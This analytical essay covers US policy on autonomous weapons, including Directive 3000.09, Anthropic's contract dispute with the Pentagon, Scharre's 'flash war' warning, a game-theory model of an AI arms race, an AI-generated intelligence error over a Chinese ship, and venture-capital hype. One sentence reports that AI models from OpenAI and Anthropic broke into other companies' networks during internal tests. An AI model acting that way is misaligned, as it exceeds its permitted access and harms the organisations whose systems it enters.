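The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't say what level is appropriate or require a human in the loop. A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launch. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system.

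Its strongest requirement is that three senior officials approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and that three approve it again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, whether the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also require a legal review, evidence from realistic tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

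Many weapons never go through these reviews, as the following examples show.

| Weapon | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank its operator picked | Semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review |
| A gun that shoots down missiles by itself to protect a crewed ship, while a sailor can stop it | Autonomous, but exempt because it defends people against a sudden or massed attack |
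| A similar supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel on a mission | Also exempt |
| A drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous, so it needs both reviews |
| A sea mine or a cyberweapon | Outside the directive |

The two exemptions for defensive guns apply only when the guns target objects, such as missiles and drones, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

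The directive therefore already accommodates the speed argument where it is strongest. The reviews it does require take place before a weapon enters service, so they don't slow the weapon down in combat.

Officials don't always describe the policy accurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop for autonomous capabilities, but the directive contains no such rule. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the categories and warns that this could lead to dangerous oversights when troops use the weapons.

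It is also hard to tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That makes it hard for companies to prove that the process is too slow or for critics to prove that it is too lenient.

The directive did not change in 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until September 3 to issue a new version and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

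Trump's memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it doesn't direct the Pentagon to remove people from decisions about force. It specifies that systems should be reliable and controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct what they do. The law firm Crowell & Moring nonetheless warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the new directive could radically change the American approach. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he urged Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

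An update could also add limits. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. If the Pentagon agreed, a targeting platform that can act without a person could need the same senior approval as a drone. Data-platform firms would then face a review that now applies mostly to hardware makers.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed limits of its own. Its draft defense bill, finished on June 10, would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft bars the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.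 It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so the committee evidently considered human supervision compatible with wider use. However, the testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could leave few people to apply the rules.

### Missiles, a jammed drone and a city street

Defense against incoming missiles is the strongest argument for removing human approval of each shot. If each approval takes ten seconds, one sailor needs 50 seconds to approve shots at five missiles. If the missiles arrive within 30 seconds, the ship is hit. Extra sailors would help, but they would all be looking at the same few seconds of radar data. They would also learn very little by waiting, since an object flying toward a warship at 300 meters a second is rarely harmless.

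Advance approval works reasonably well here because the crew can describe the target precisely. The weapon engages fast objects heading for the ship, and the crew can switch it off when friendly aircraft are near. Even this kind of sorting can fail, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003. But giving up automatic defense would probably cause more deaths than it prevented, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require that.

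The problem with a jammed drone is the lost connection, not a slow pilot. If the link fails just before the drone reaches a tank the pilot has already picked, software can finish the attack, and the directive counts the weapon as semi-autonomous. The pilot made the decision, and little is likely to change in the last few seconds. Luckey is right that an army that forbade this would give the enemy an easy defense.

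Suppose instead that the link fails 20 kilometers away, before the pilot has picked anything. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone needs 12 minutes to reach the area and must then search for a target by itself. The commander may have approved an attack on "tanks in that valley", but in the meantime the tanks could leave and a repair crew could arrive with a tractor. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but not a whole model of tank, so this drone would need the senior reviews.

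The drone could also turn back, circle until the signal returns, or land. Each choice risks losing the drone and the chance to strike, which matters a great deal to soldiers those tanks are about to attack. A commander might reasonably let the drone continue in an empty valley where both armies have been fighting for months, but doing so near a village would be reckless. A more reliable link to the pilot would weaken the case for autonomy.

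The argument is weakest for combat in cities. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, contrasts the open sky with a street full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and frightened people. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window might be hanging laundry or aiming a rifle. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat among civilians.

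A simple calculation shows why a city is so hard even for accurate software. Imagine a district with 1,000 people, ten of whom are fighters, and a system that classifies fighters and civilians correctly 95 percent of the time. It will flag 9.5 fighters on average. It will also flag 5 percent of the 990 civilians, or 49.5 people. So

49.5 / (49.5 + 9.5) ≈ 84 percent

of the people it flags are civilians. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, half of them still are. The numbers are invented, and a soldier with the same error rate and the same single glance would do no better. But the soldier, or an analyst watching through a drone's camera, can often wait to see whether the person at the window picks up a shirt or a rifle.

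Delay can also matter in cities. If a car carrying an enemy commander turns a corner and disappears, the attacker loses an opportunity, which is less serious than a ship losing its crew because it waited too long. Troops under fire from a window can't spend ten minutes discussing it, but they can already see who is shooting and are allowed to defend themselves. Neither situation justifies sending a machine to search a whole district for people to kill.

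### Error, law and automation bias

Advocates reply to most worries about mistakes by pointing out that soldiers make them too. Ramos describes one such mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching from the same place. He authorized them to shoot, and they wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented this.

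He still wants a person to make the decision, mainly because he believes AI can't exercise judgment however much data and computing power it gets. This is the weakest part of his case, because AI has improved so quickly that claims about what it can never do have often been wrong. A machine also doesn't get tired after twenty hours or want revenge, as the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* notes in its summary of the arguments for autonomy. His story is more persuasive as an argument for software that challenges a commander's decision, which an army can use without letting it fire weapons.

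Software acting alone should be compared with a person using the same good software, in the same place and with the same amount of time. Human error rates alone don't show which performs better. If the person and the software make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. Software errors can also spread further than human ones. While a tired sniper may misjudge one window, a fault in the code of a thousand drones can repeat the same mistake a thousand times before anyone notices. When both sides use such systems, the systems' reactions to each other add a risk of accidental escalation.

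The law of war doesn't explicitly require a person to approve every shot. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends partly on time, so a crew under missile attack has to check less than a headquarters with a day to study a building. Time pressure can therefore excuse a hurried decision when circumstances force it, but it is a much weaker excuse when an army creates that pressure by choosing to strike faster than its staff can check targets.

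Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is the hardest judgment to hand over to software in advance. The value of hitting a truck may change within an hour if the battle moves, and the danger to civilians changes when a school lets out. Commanders remain legally responsible for what their weapons do, but that responsibility doesn't protect anyone from an error the operator couldn't foresee or stop.

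Human approval has its own weakness in automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed problems it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even though their other instruments were accurate and showed otherwise. The group without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

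Advocates could use this result to argue that if officers only click "approve", the click adds delay without adding safety. They would often be right during a missile attack. When there is time, it is better to improve the check by giving the reviewer a second source of information and a chance to consider it without rushing. The strike on the school in Minab, which came after data had gone uncorrected for years, illustrates that a person in the loop can also approve a mistake.

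### Suppliers' restrictions and Anthropic

The third dispute is about who sets the limits. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted a policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could not accept the Pentagon's terms "in good conscience". He said fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them.

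Speed came up in one exchange, which the two sides describe differently. A defense official told The Washington Post in February that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to missile defense uses. A military that had to call a supplier first would have good reason to object, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. But if Anthropic had already allowed missile defense, the example had little bearing on the restrictions in dispute.

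The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then signed an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. Karp, whose company Palantir uses Anthropic's Claude in its products, took the government's side at an Andreessen Horowitz conference in March. *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports his warning that if technology companies took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, the public would want to nationalize them. Losing Claude would force Palantir to rebuild parts of its platform around other models. So Karp had business and political reasons for his position, and he didn't argue that restrictions would make weapons too slow.

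Luckey objected on democratic grounds, arguing on social media that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on how fast wars are. A company that can change its terms at will shouldn't be able to decide mid-war which operations go ahead. But a supplier that states its limits before signing isn't overruling anyone, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, as it did. Labeling a company a security risk goes well beyond choosing another supplier. And since Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any weapon, a contract may be the only place where a firm limit appears in writing.

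Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of them in late March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure. Horowitz called the dispute "ongoing" in June, according to the news site PureSource News.

By then Trump had turned the government's position into general policy. His June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the military depends on. The stated reason is that the tools must be available in a conflict. The White House evidently took seriously the fear of a wartime shutoff, which Shyam Sankar of Palantir had dismissed.

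As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The order extends to subcontractors, so a data-platform firm that builds its product on another company's model has a strong reason to avoid models whose makers restrict their use, even if it doesn't object to the restrictions.

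## How a warning about flash wars became a reason to speed up

The forecast that machines will outpace people in war can also be a reason to keep people in control. Paul Scharre made this argument in 2016, a year before Luckey and his partners founded Anduril. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the military's first policy on autonomous weapons.

### From the flash crash to the flash war

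In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asked how much damage autonomous weapons do when they go wrong, leaving aside whether they are legal or moral. The damage depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is and how long it takes someone to step in. Suppose a faulty gun picks a wrong target every six seconds. If its supervisor needs two minutes to notice the fault and switch the gun off, it fires at 20 wrong targets. If the gun needs approval for each target, the supervisor may approve the first mistake but has a chance to notice it before the second.

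The Patriot air defense system partly fits this account, since two of its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit allied jets. An operator approved the shot at the British jet, so having a human in the loop did not prevent that mistake. But people could still halt the batteries, and Scharre thinks a version nobody could stop might have shot down many more planes.

He doubts that testing can remove the risk, because complicated systems sometimes fail in ways their designers never imagined. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures "normal accidents". Even a very low failure rate matters if the system has enough chances to fail. Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion. If one encounter in every 10,000 led to a mistaken attack, two million encounters would produce 200 attacks on friendly planes.

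Unlike airlines and nuclear power plants, armed forces also have to deal with an enemy's software, which they can't test their systems against because the enemy keeps it secret. They can test their own systems together, but if the two sides' systems react badly to each other, both sides may find out only in a crisis.

Scharre took his example of such a reaction from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. According to US regulators, the fall began when an automated program took 20 minutes to complete a very large sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within milliseconds, reacted to the sale, and prices collapsed. Trading firms don't show their programs to competitors, so nobody could have tested beforehand how the programs would behave together.

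The cause of the flash crash is still in dispute. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using trading programs to manipulate the market, and independent researchers think several causes combined. Scharre's argument holds either way, because in every account automated trading at least made the fall worse. If the trader did help cause the crash by exploiting how other firms' programs behaved, that is another reason to worry, because an enemy would try the same thing.

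Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. These breakers halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Wars have no equivalent of an exchange that can stop both sides, so Scharre argued that armed forces must build in their own safeguards. A person who approves each engagement works somewhat like a circuit breaker, since one error can't lead straight to the next.

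Paul Scharre was warning of a "flash war" in 2018. His book *Army of None*, published that year, has a part with that title, which includes a chapter on "an arms race in speed". His *Foreign Policy* article "A Million Mistakes a Second", also from 2018, warned that accidents could cause conflicts to spiral out of control. It also mentioned a "battlefield singularity", a term Chinese military academics use for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

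In *Army of None*, a talk given in May about his book of the same name, Scharre (2018) imagined how such an accident might begin. China had once seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, then apologized and returned it after the United States protested. Scharre imagined that a Chinese robot had seized the drone instead, and that the drone had carried a gun and instructions to shoot anything that tried to grab it. Each navy might consider its own instructions reasonable, yet the two machines could exchange fire without anyone in either government having decided to fight.

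### How far the analogy goes

In the same talk, Scharre said that a flash war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible". Robots at sea or on land take time to move, so people can usually begin reacting. A boat traveling at 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cover ten kilometers. Missiles leave much less time, but even a supersonic missile is slow compared with a trading program.

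Computer networks worried him more, because programs there can attack and respond within milliseconds. In a 2016 contest held by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, computers searched for weaknesses in software, repaired those on their own networks and exploited those on their rivals', without needing people to take part in each exchange. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that software from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. These incidents didn't involve two military systems responding to each other, but they make unplanned attacks by software seem more plausible than they did in 2018.

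The comparison with the stock market also understates the harm a flash war could do. In 2010, share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour and the exchanges canceled the most extreme trades, but a missile strike on a ship can't be undone. The sailors' deaths would also give their government a reason to keep fighting, even after it learned that the first shot was an accident.

People aren't always a good safeguard either. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, whose writers include an Army battalion commander and a former bond trader, points out that investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling in the panic. It also describes a commander who has minutes to respond to a warning that Russian tanks are crossing a NATO border, using a list of options drafted by an AI system. The commander would probably choose one without much checking, so a human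 in the loop might only delay the escalation.

Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), used fiction to make a similar point. In their story, American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange in 2024. Nobody is sure afterward what caused the "flash war", but historians are confident that neither side had used fully autonomous weapons. If something like this is possible, the warning also applies to software that only advises people, and Palantir's assurance that a human stays in the loop wouldn't fully address it.

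Scharre's best example of a human safeguard is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov doubted the new system and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Ground radar detected nothing, and he correctly reported a malfunction.

In a later interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Scharre said an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that a large language model might have enough context to reason about why five missiles would be strange. Her objection is fair, because current models can weigh evidence that their developers never wrote rules for. But Petrov's evidence included a second, independent set of sensors, and any good system, human or automated, would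 need one too.

### What Scharre says now

In the interview, Scharre said that large-scale war at machine speed might be several decades away. He expects it to develop from today's missile defenses, until swarms of drones fight along a whole front and people can only change the drones' general instructions, like coaches on the sidelines. AI has been improving so quickly that his estimate may be too long, although drones would still need time to fly.

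Scharre sees strong competitive pressure to take people out of the loop in at least some situations, and thinks autonomous weapons may be acceptable in some of them. He is most concerned about keeping human control over escalation. A government can tell an officer to use force in self-defense but not to start a war, and trust that officer to work out what this means in an unclear situation. Scharre isn't sure AI systems would understand the consequences the same way. He thinks adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made it more dangerous.

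He doesn't think all automation makes people hurry. In nuclear warning systems, software that checked alarms faster and more reliably could give leaders more minutes to decide. He considers this a legitimate use, though the risks are serious if the software is wrong. Like Thunderforge, the Pentagon's planning project, it would speed up the machine's part of the work so that people have more time for theirs.

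Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but says he doesn't know how to put one into practice. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes treaties that would require military AI systems to measure escalation, for instance by the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapons. If the total rose too quickly, the systems on both sides would pause or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued.

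Inspectors would have trouble checking whether a country had disabled the pause, a weakness the proposal shares with other agreements about software. An attacker could also seize an island quickly and then benefit when the pause stopped the counterattack. The Center concedes that defenders might suffer short-term defeats and suggests rules that would let them respond in proportion. Even so, a country that expected to be attacked would have little reason to agree to the proposal.

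### The same forecast, different fears

The table compares Scharre's position with the industry's premises and conclusions.

| | Scharre's warning | The industry argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Machines may outpace people in large-scale war, perhaps in several decades | Future wars will run at machine speed |
| Who loses | Possibly both sides, if fighting starts or spreads by accident | The slower side |
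| Human approval | A safeguard that can stop an error from repeating | A delay that an enemy can exploit |
| Main danger | Rival systems interacting in ways nobody has tested | An enemy with a lead |
| Slow procurement | Gives people time to make moral and political choices | Leaves troops without the tools they need |
| Conclusion | Keep people in control, especially of escalation | Buy faster and put fewer limits on autonomy |

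The entry on procurement comes from Scharre's 2018 talk. When an audience member worried that the technology was moving too fast for moral choices, he answered that the slowness of defense acquisition was "going to buy you time". He was describing the American system and agreed that other countries might act differently. He wasn't recommending slow acquisition as a safety policy, and a delay that affects only one side gives that side little protection.

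The two positions agree about missile defense. Scharre accepted in 2016 that a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators, and that they should then supervise an automatic system instead of approving every shot. He compared this with chess, where at the time a person working with a computer could play better than the computer alone, except in games with only 30 to 60 seconds to move.

Advocates and Scharre differ most over a crisis in which nobody has fired yet. Advocates want defenses already switched on in case the enemy fires first, while Scharre wants to keep a machine from firing the first shot by mistake during a tense encounter between two navies. Keeping automatic modes off in peacetime would reduce that risk, but it could leave a crew without them in a surprise attack, when it needs them most.

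### A two-player game

The disagreement is easier to see in a simple game. Two rival countries, A and B, each choose either to race, which means taking people out of military decisions to react faster, or to show restraint. These are A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. Higher numbers are better.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

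Country A does better by racing whatever country B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It fits the industry argument well because the worst outcome for a country is to be the only one that holds back.

If the two countries' systems set off a flash war when both race, the payoff for joint racing falls from 2 to 0. A still does better by racing if B shows restraint (4 against 3), but if B races, A does better by holding back (1 against 0). "They will do it, so we must" is then no longer a good argument, because B's decision to race is now a reason for A to hold back.

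Restraint isn't always the better choice either. If *q* is the probability that B races, A can expect 4(1 − *q*) from racing and 3(1 − *q*) + *q* from restraint, so racing is better only if *q* is below one half. A country that expects its rival to hold back therefore still has a reason to race, and an agreement on joint restraint would need some way to detect or punish cheating.

The zero also assumes that a flash war is certain if both sides race. If it happens with probability *p*, and joint racing is otherwise worth 2, the expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*). That is still better than the 1 from holding back alone as long as *p* is below 50 percent. But a war between nuclear powers could be far worse than 0. If it is worth −98, the expected payoff from joint racing is

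2(1 − *p*) − 98*p* = 2 − 100*p*,

which is better than 1 only if *p* is below 1 percent. Nobody knows what *p* is. Scharre's doubts about physical flash wars suggest that it is low for boats and drones, at least for now, but a low probability isn't very reassuring if the systems could draw in nuclear forces.

The possibility of a flash war can give a country a reason to hurry. If A is the first to commit to racing, and B sees and believes this, B's best response is to hold back, and A gets 4. This is probably the most direct argument from Scharre's warning to the industry's conclusion. Trying to commit first is also very risky, because B may try the same thing, and if both commit before either finds out about the other, both get 0.

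The game oversimplifies by treating racing as a single choice. A country could buy interceptors quickly and still require a person to approve attacks on ships. The danger of a flash war comes from how systems act once they are in use, so it is a reason not to remove human control and has little to do with how fast a government signs contracts. Anduril's 2022 manifesto was about procurement, so it could be right even if everything Scharre fears is true.

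### Did the companies reverse the warning?

Defense companies don't seem to use the words "flash war" as a reason to buy their products. This is hard to prove because their executives speak in public so often, but the best-known statements by Schimpf, Brose, Sankar, Karp and Luckey rely on other arguments. The term would also be an odd choice for a company that sells autonomous weapons. The companies do share Scharre's premise that machines will act faster than people can follow.

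People have used the phrase "machine speed" to describe both a danger and a benefit. In his 2018 talk, Scharre used it to describe the danger of autonomous systems interacting. In 2025, Doug Beck of the Defense Innovation Unit used it to describe how Scale AI's planning software was supposed to help. But Beck was a government official, and the phrase is common enough that he may not have taken it from Scharre or anyone else.

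The dates also make a simple reversal unlikely. In July 2017, John Allen and Amir Husain presented hyperwar in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, as a kind of conflict for which the United States had to prepare. Allen was a retired Marine general who had commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, and Husain was chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company. So an executive whose company sold AI was already arguing from the speed of future war a year before Scharre's book came out.

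An AI executive had promoted the idea of hyperwar. Scharre later borrowed the word for a warning, which is the opposite of what critics of the industry might expect. *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, treats hyperwar as something that could spiral out of human control.

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary until 2017 and a supporter of military AI, had also raised the competitive problem. He asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. He did not recommend that the Pentagon copy them. After leaving office, he joined the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank where Scharre worked. General Paul Selva, then the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, shared the concern about faster enemies but wanted people to stay in control.

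Scharre himself has always treated competition as real. In his 2016 report, he wrote that an enemy's autonomous weapons might make supervised automatic weapons desirable in more situations. In his 2018 article, he acknowledged that faster reactions are a powerful advantage. In June 2026, Scharre (2026) warned that the United States could not expect the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. He thinks these technologies already let weaker opponents do more damage, as in the war with Iran.

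The fear of accidents and the fear of falling behind therefore developed together, partly among the same people in Washington. The companies mostly kept the half of the argument for restraint that helps them, rather than reversing the argument. An "arms race in speed" involves both the pressure to keep up and the danger created when everyone does. Someone who treats the enemy's decision to race as settled, and leaves out the flash war, is comparing only two payoffs in the game, the 2 for racing and the 1 for holding back.

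Advocates have an honest reason to emphasize that comparison. Many soldiers have died because an enemy had better weapons, while nobody has yet seen a flash war between armed forces. A defense minister also can't decide what China builds, though the minister's own purchases have some influence on it. If the United States removes people from decisions in order to match a Chinese system that doesn't exist yet, it gives Chinese planners a good reason to build one.

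### The Chinese ship

The closest recent example of AI nearly leading to a confrontation between major powers unfolded much more slowly than a flash war would. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 18, 2026) described an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

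According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other when it circulated through the military. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

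Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the discovery to a Special Operations Command analyst, but the other accounts say an analyst there had made the mistake, so this is probably a misreading of CNN's story. None of the accounts explains what made the officials check.

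CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China and the United States settled the seizure of the underwater drone with a protest and an apology, and they might have settled a mistaken boarding too. But the drone had no crew, and both governments would have found it much harder to back down if American troops had boarded a Chinese ship and someone had started shooting. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination was also unknown.

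In this case, a single chatbot made a mistake and people passed it on. It wasn't a flash war, because no Chinese system was reacting to an American one. The Americans also probably had hours or more to check the report before sending anyone to board, since a cargo ship sailing at 15 knots covers less than 700 kilometers a day. Biddle emphasizes that the mistake happened under direct human supervision.

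The incident supports Scharre's view of people as a safeguard, though they nearly acted too late. It also fits the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's doubts, since several people seem to have trusted the report before anyone checked it. Even careful Navy officers could have approved the boarding if all they had was a false report in a familiar format.

Officials justify the military's rapid adoption of AI partly by saying that it speeds up decisions such as which targets to strike and which forces to move, according to The Jerusalem Post. They also say the country must not fall behind China. Neither reason would have justified hurrying in this case. A rule that someone must compare an AI-assisted report with the original intelligence before troops act on it might have added a few hours, and the ship would still have been at sea. Schuler notes that different parts of the military use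 different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

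## The charge that talk of speed is marketing

Some critics think defense startups and their investors help spread the fear of falling behind China and profit from it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has made this charge in the most detail.

### How venture capital rewards urgency

*From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) begins by explaining how a venture fund makes money. Pension funds, insurers and rich individuals supply the capital, which the fund's managers use to buy stakes in young companies. They usually aim to sell those stakes within 10 to 12 years, on the stock market or to a larger company. Most of the startups fail or stay small, so a few have to make up for the rest. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns.

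Suppose a fund invests $2 million in each of 50 companies and wants to turn its $100 million into $300 million. If three companies (6 percent) bring in 60 percent of that, each has to return

0.6 × 300 / 3 = $60 million,

or 30 times what the fund paid. Growing 30-fold in ten years means growing about 40 percent a year. Investors expect the world's defense market to grow by 4.4 percent a year until 2030, according to Schwarz (2026), in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*. At that rate it would be only about one and a half times as large after ten years. A startup can get some of the difference from investors who pay more for each dollar of sales. For the rest, it has to take business from older contractors or persuade governments to buy things they weren't planning to buy.

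Startups raise money in rounds, and each round is supposed to value the company more highly than the last. Schwarz put the usual interval between rounds at 12 to 18 months in the 2025 article and 18 to 24 months in the 2026 essay. Pentagon budgets take about as long to prepare, so a company may have to raise its next round before the Pentagon could have paid for the product it demonstrated at the last one. Without sales, the company needs a convincing story about future sales, and Schwarz concludes that startups are "compelled to overpromise".

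Schwarz finds that these stories are mostly about urgency, crisis and patriotism, and that they present an AI-driven future as inevitable. She borrows the phrase "valorizing crisis" from Mark Howard, who studies venture capital. A crisis only has to be plausible to raise a company's value, and investors may have sold their stakes before anyone finds out whether it happens. The speed-of-war argument suits this purpose because generals who expect a war with China soon won't want to wait twelve years for a missile, and if they think AI is certain to decide that war, they will mainly consider which AI to buy.

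Her best evidence about timing comes from Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped build the government's Defense Innovation Unit. They wrote that no chief executive trying to book revenue before the next venture round "can wait for the earth to circle the sun twice". So the unit designed its quick contracts at least partly around the companies' fundraising, not the pace of combat. That isn't necessarily a bad reason, because if a company with a useful drone goes bankrupt while waiting for a contract, the troops lose the drone too.

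In the 2026 essay, Schwarz goes further and suggests that venture capital itself makes the world less stable, because companies that need conflict for their returns will encourage it. She describes Darkstar, an initiative that helps startups test weapons with Ukrainian brigades, which also raises the startups' valuations. This is good evidence that investors gain from the war but poor evidence that they make wars more likely, since Russia didn't invade Ukraine for the benefit of American venture funds, and Ukraine would need weapons whoever financed them.

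### What the other critics add

In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, examines a wider range of companies, including large technology firms and private equity as well as startups and venture funds. This matters for Schwarz's explanation, because a company the size of Microsoft doesn't have to impress investors every 18 months. Yet Microsoft was the original contractor for the Army's augmented-reality headset, one of the Pentagon's most disappointing technology projects, so funding rounds can't be the only reason companies promise too much.

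*Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024), published by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, traces the same problem back through a history of "miracle weapons" that fell short of expectations. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon set up sensors and communications systems to find enemy fighters in the jungle. General William Westmoreland thought this "electronic battlefield" might change war as much as the tank had. North Vietnam responded with decoys, including fake bridges, and won the war.

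After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors found that each destroyed target had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. Venture capital did not drive these claims, and Westmoreland had no startup to promote. Sincere belief in new technology can therefore lead to the same exaggerations as a sales target.

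The institute's own forecasts have a mixed record. It correctly doubted that the Pentagon could field thousands of cheap drones on time under the Replicator program. It also wrote that Ukraine depended mainly on conventional weapons such as Javelin missiles, artillery and armored vehicles, but by 2025 Ukrainian officials were attributing most Russian casualties to drones. People were still steering most of those drones, so the drones' success doesn't prove that the war runs at machine speed.

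Jonathan Panter, a former US Navy officer, is friendlier to the companies and calls Anduril "a good company". But in *A Skeptic's View of the Hype Machine and Business Model* (2025), he distrusts how quickly everyone came to hold the same opinions about future war. He points to a Wall Street Journal editorial that was nearly half quotations from Anduril's Christian Brose.

Panter is skeptical of "cheap mass", the idea that large numbers of inexpensive weapons will beat a few expensive ones, and says little about speed. He notes that Ukraine's drone boats could leave from its own shore and travel short distances, while in the Pacific, large crewed ships would have to carry such boats much of the way. He also doubts that anyone can get rich selling cheap hardware, because armies stop buying once their warehouses are full, unless a major war uses up the weapons.

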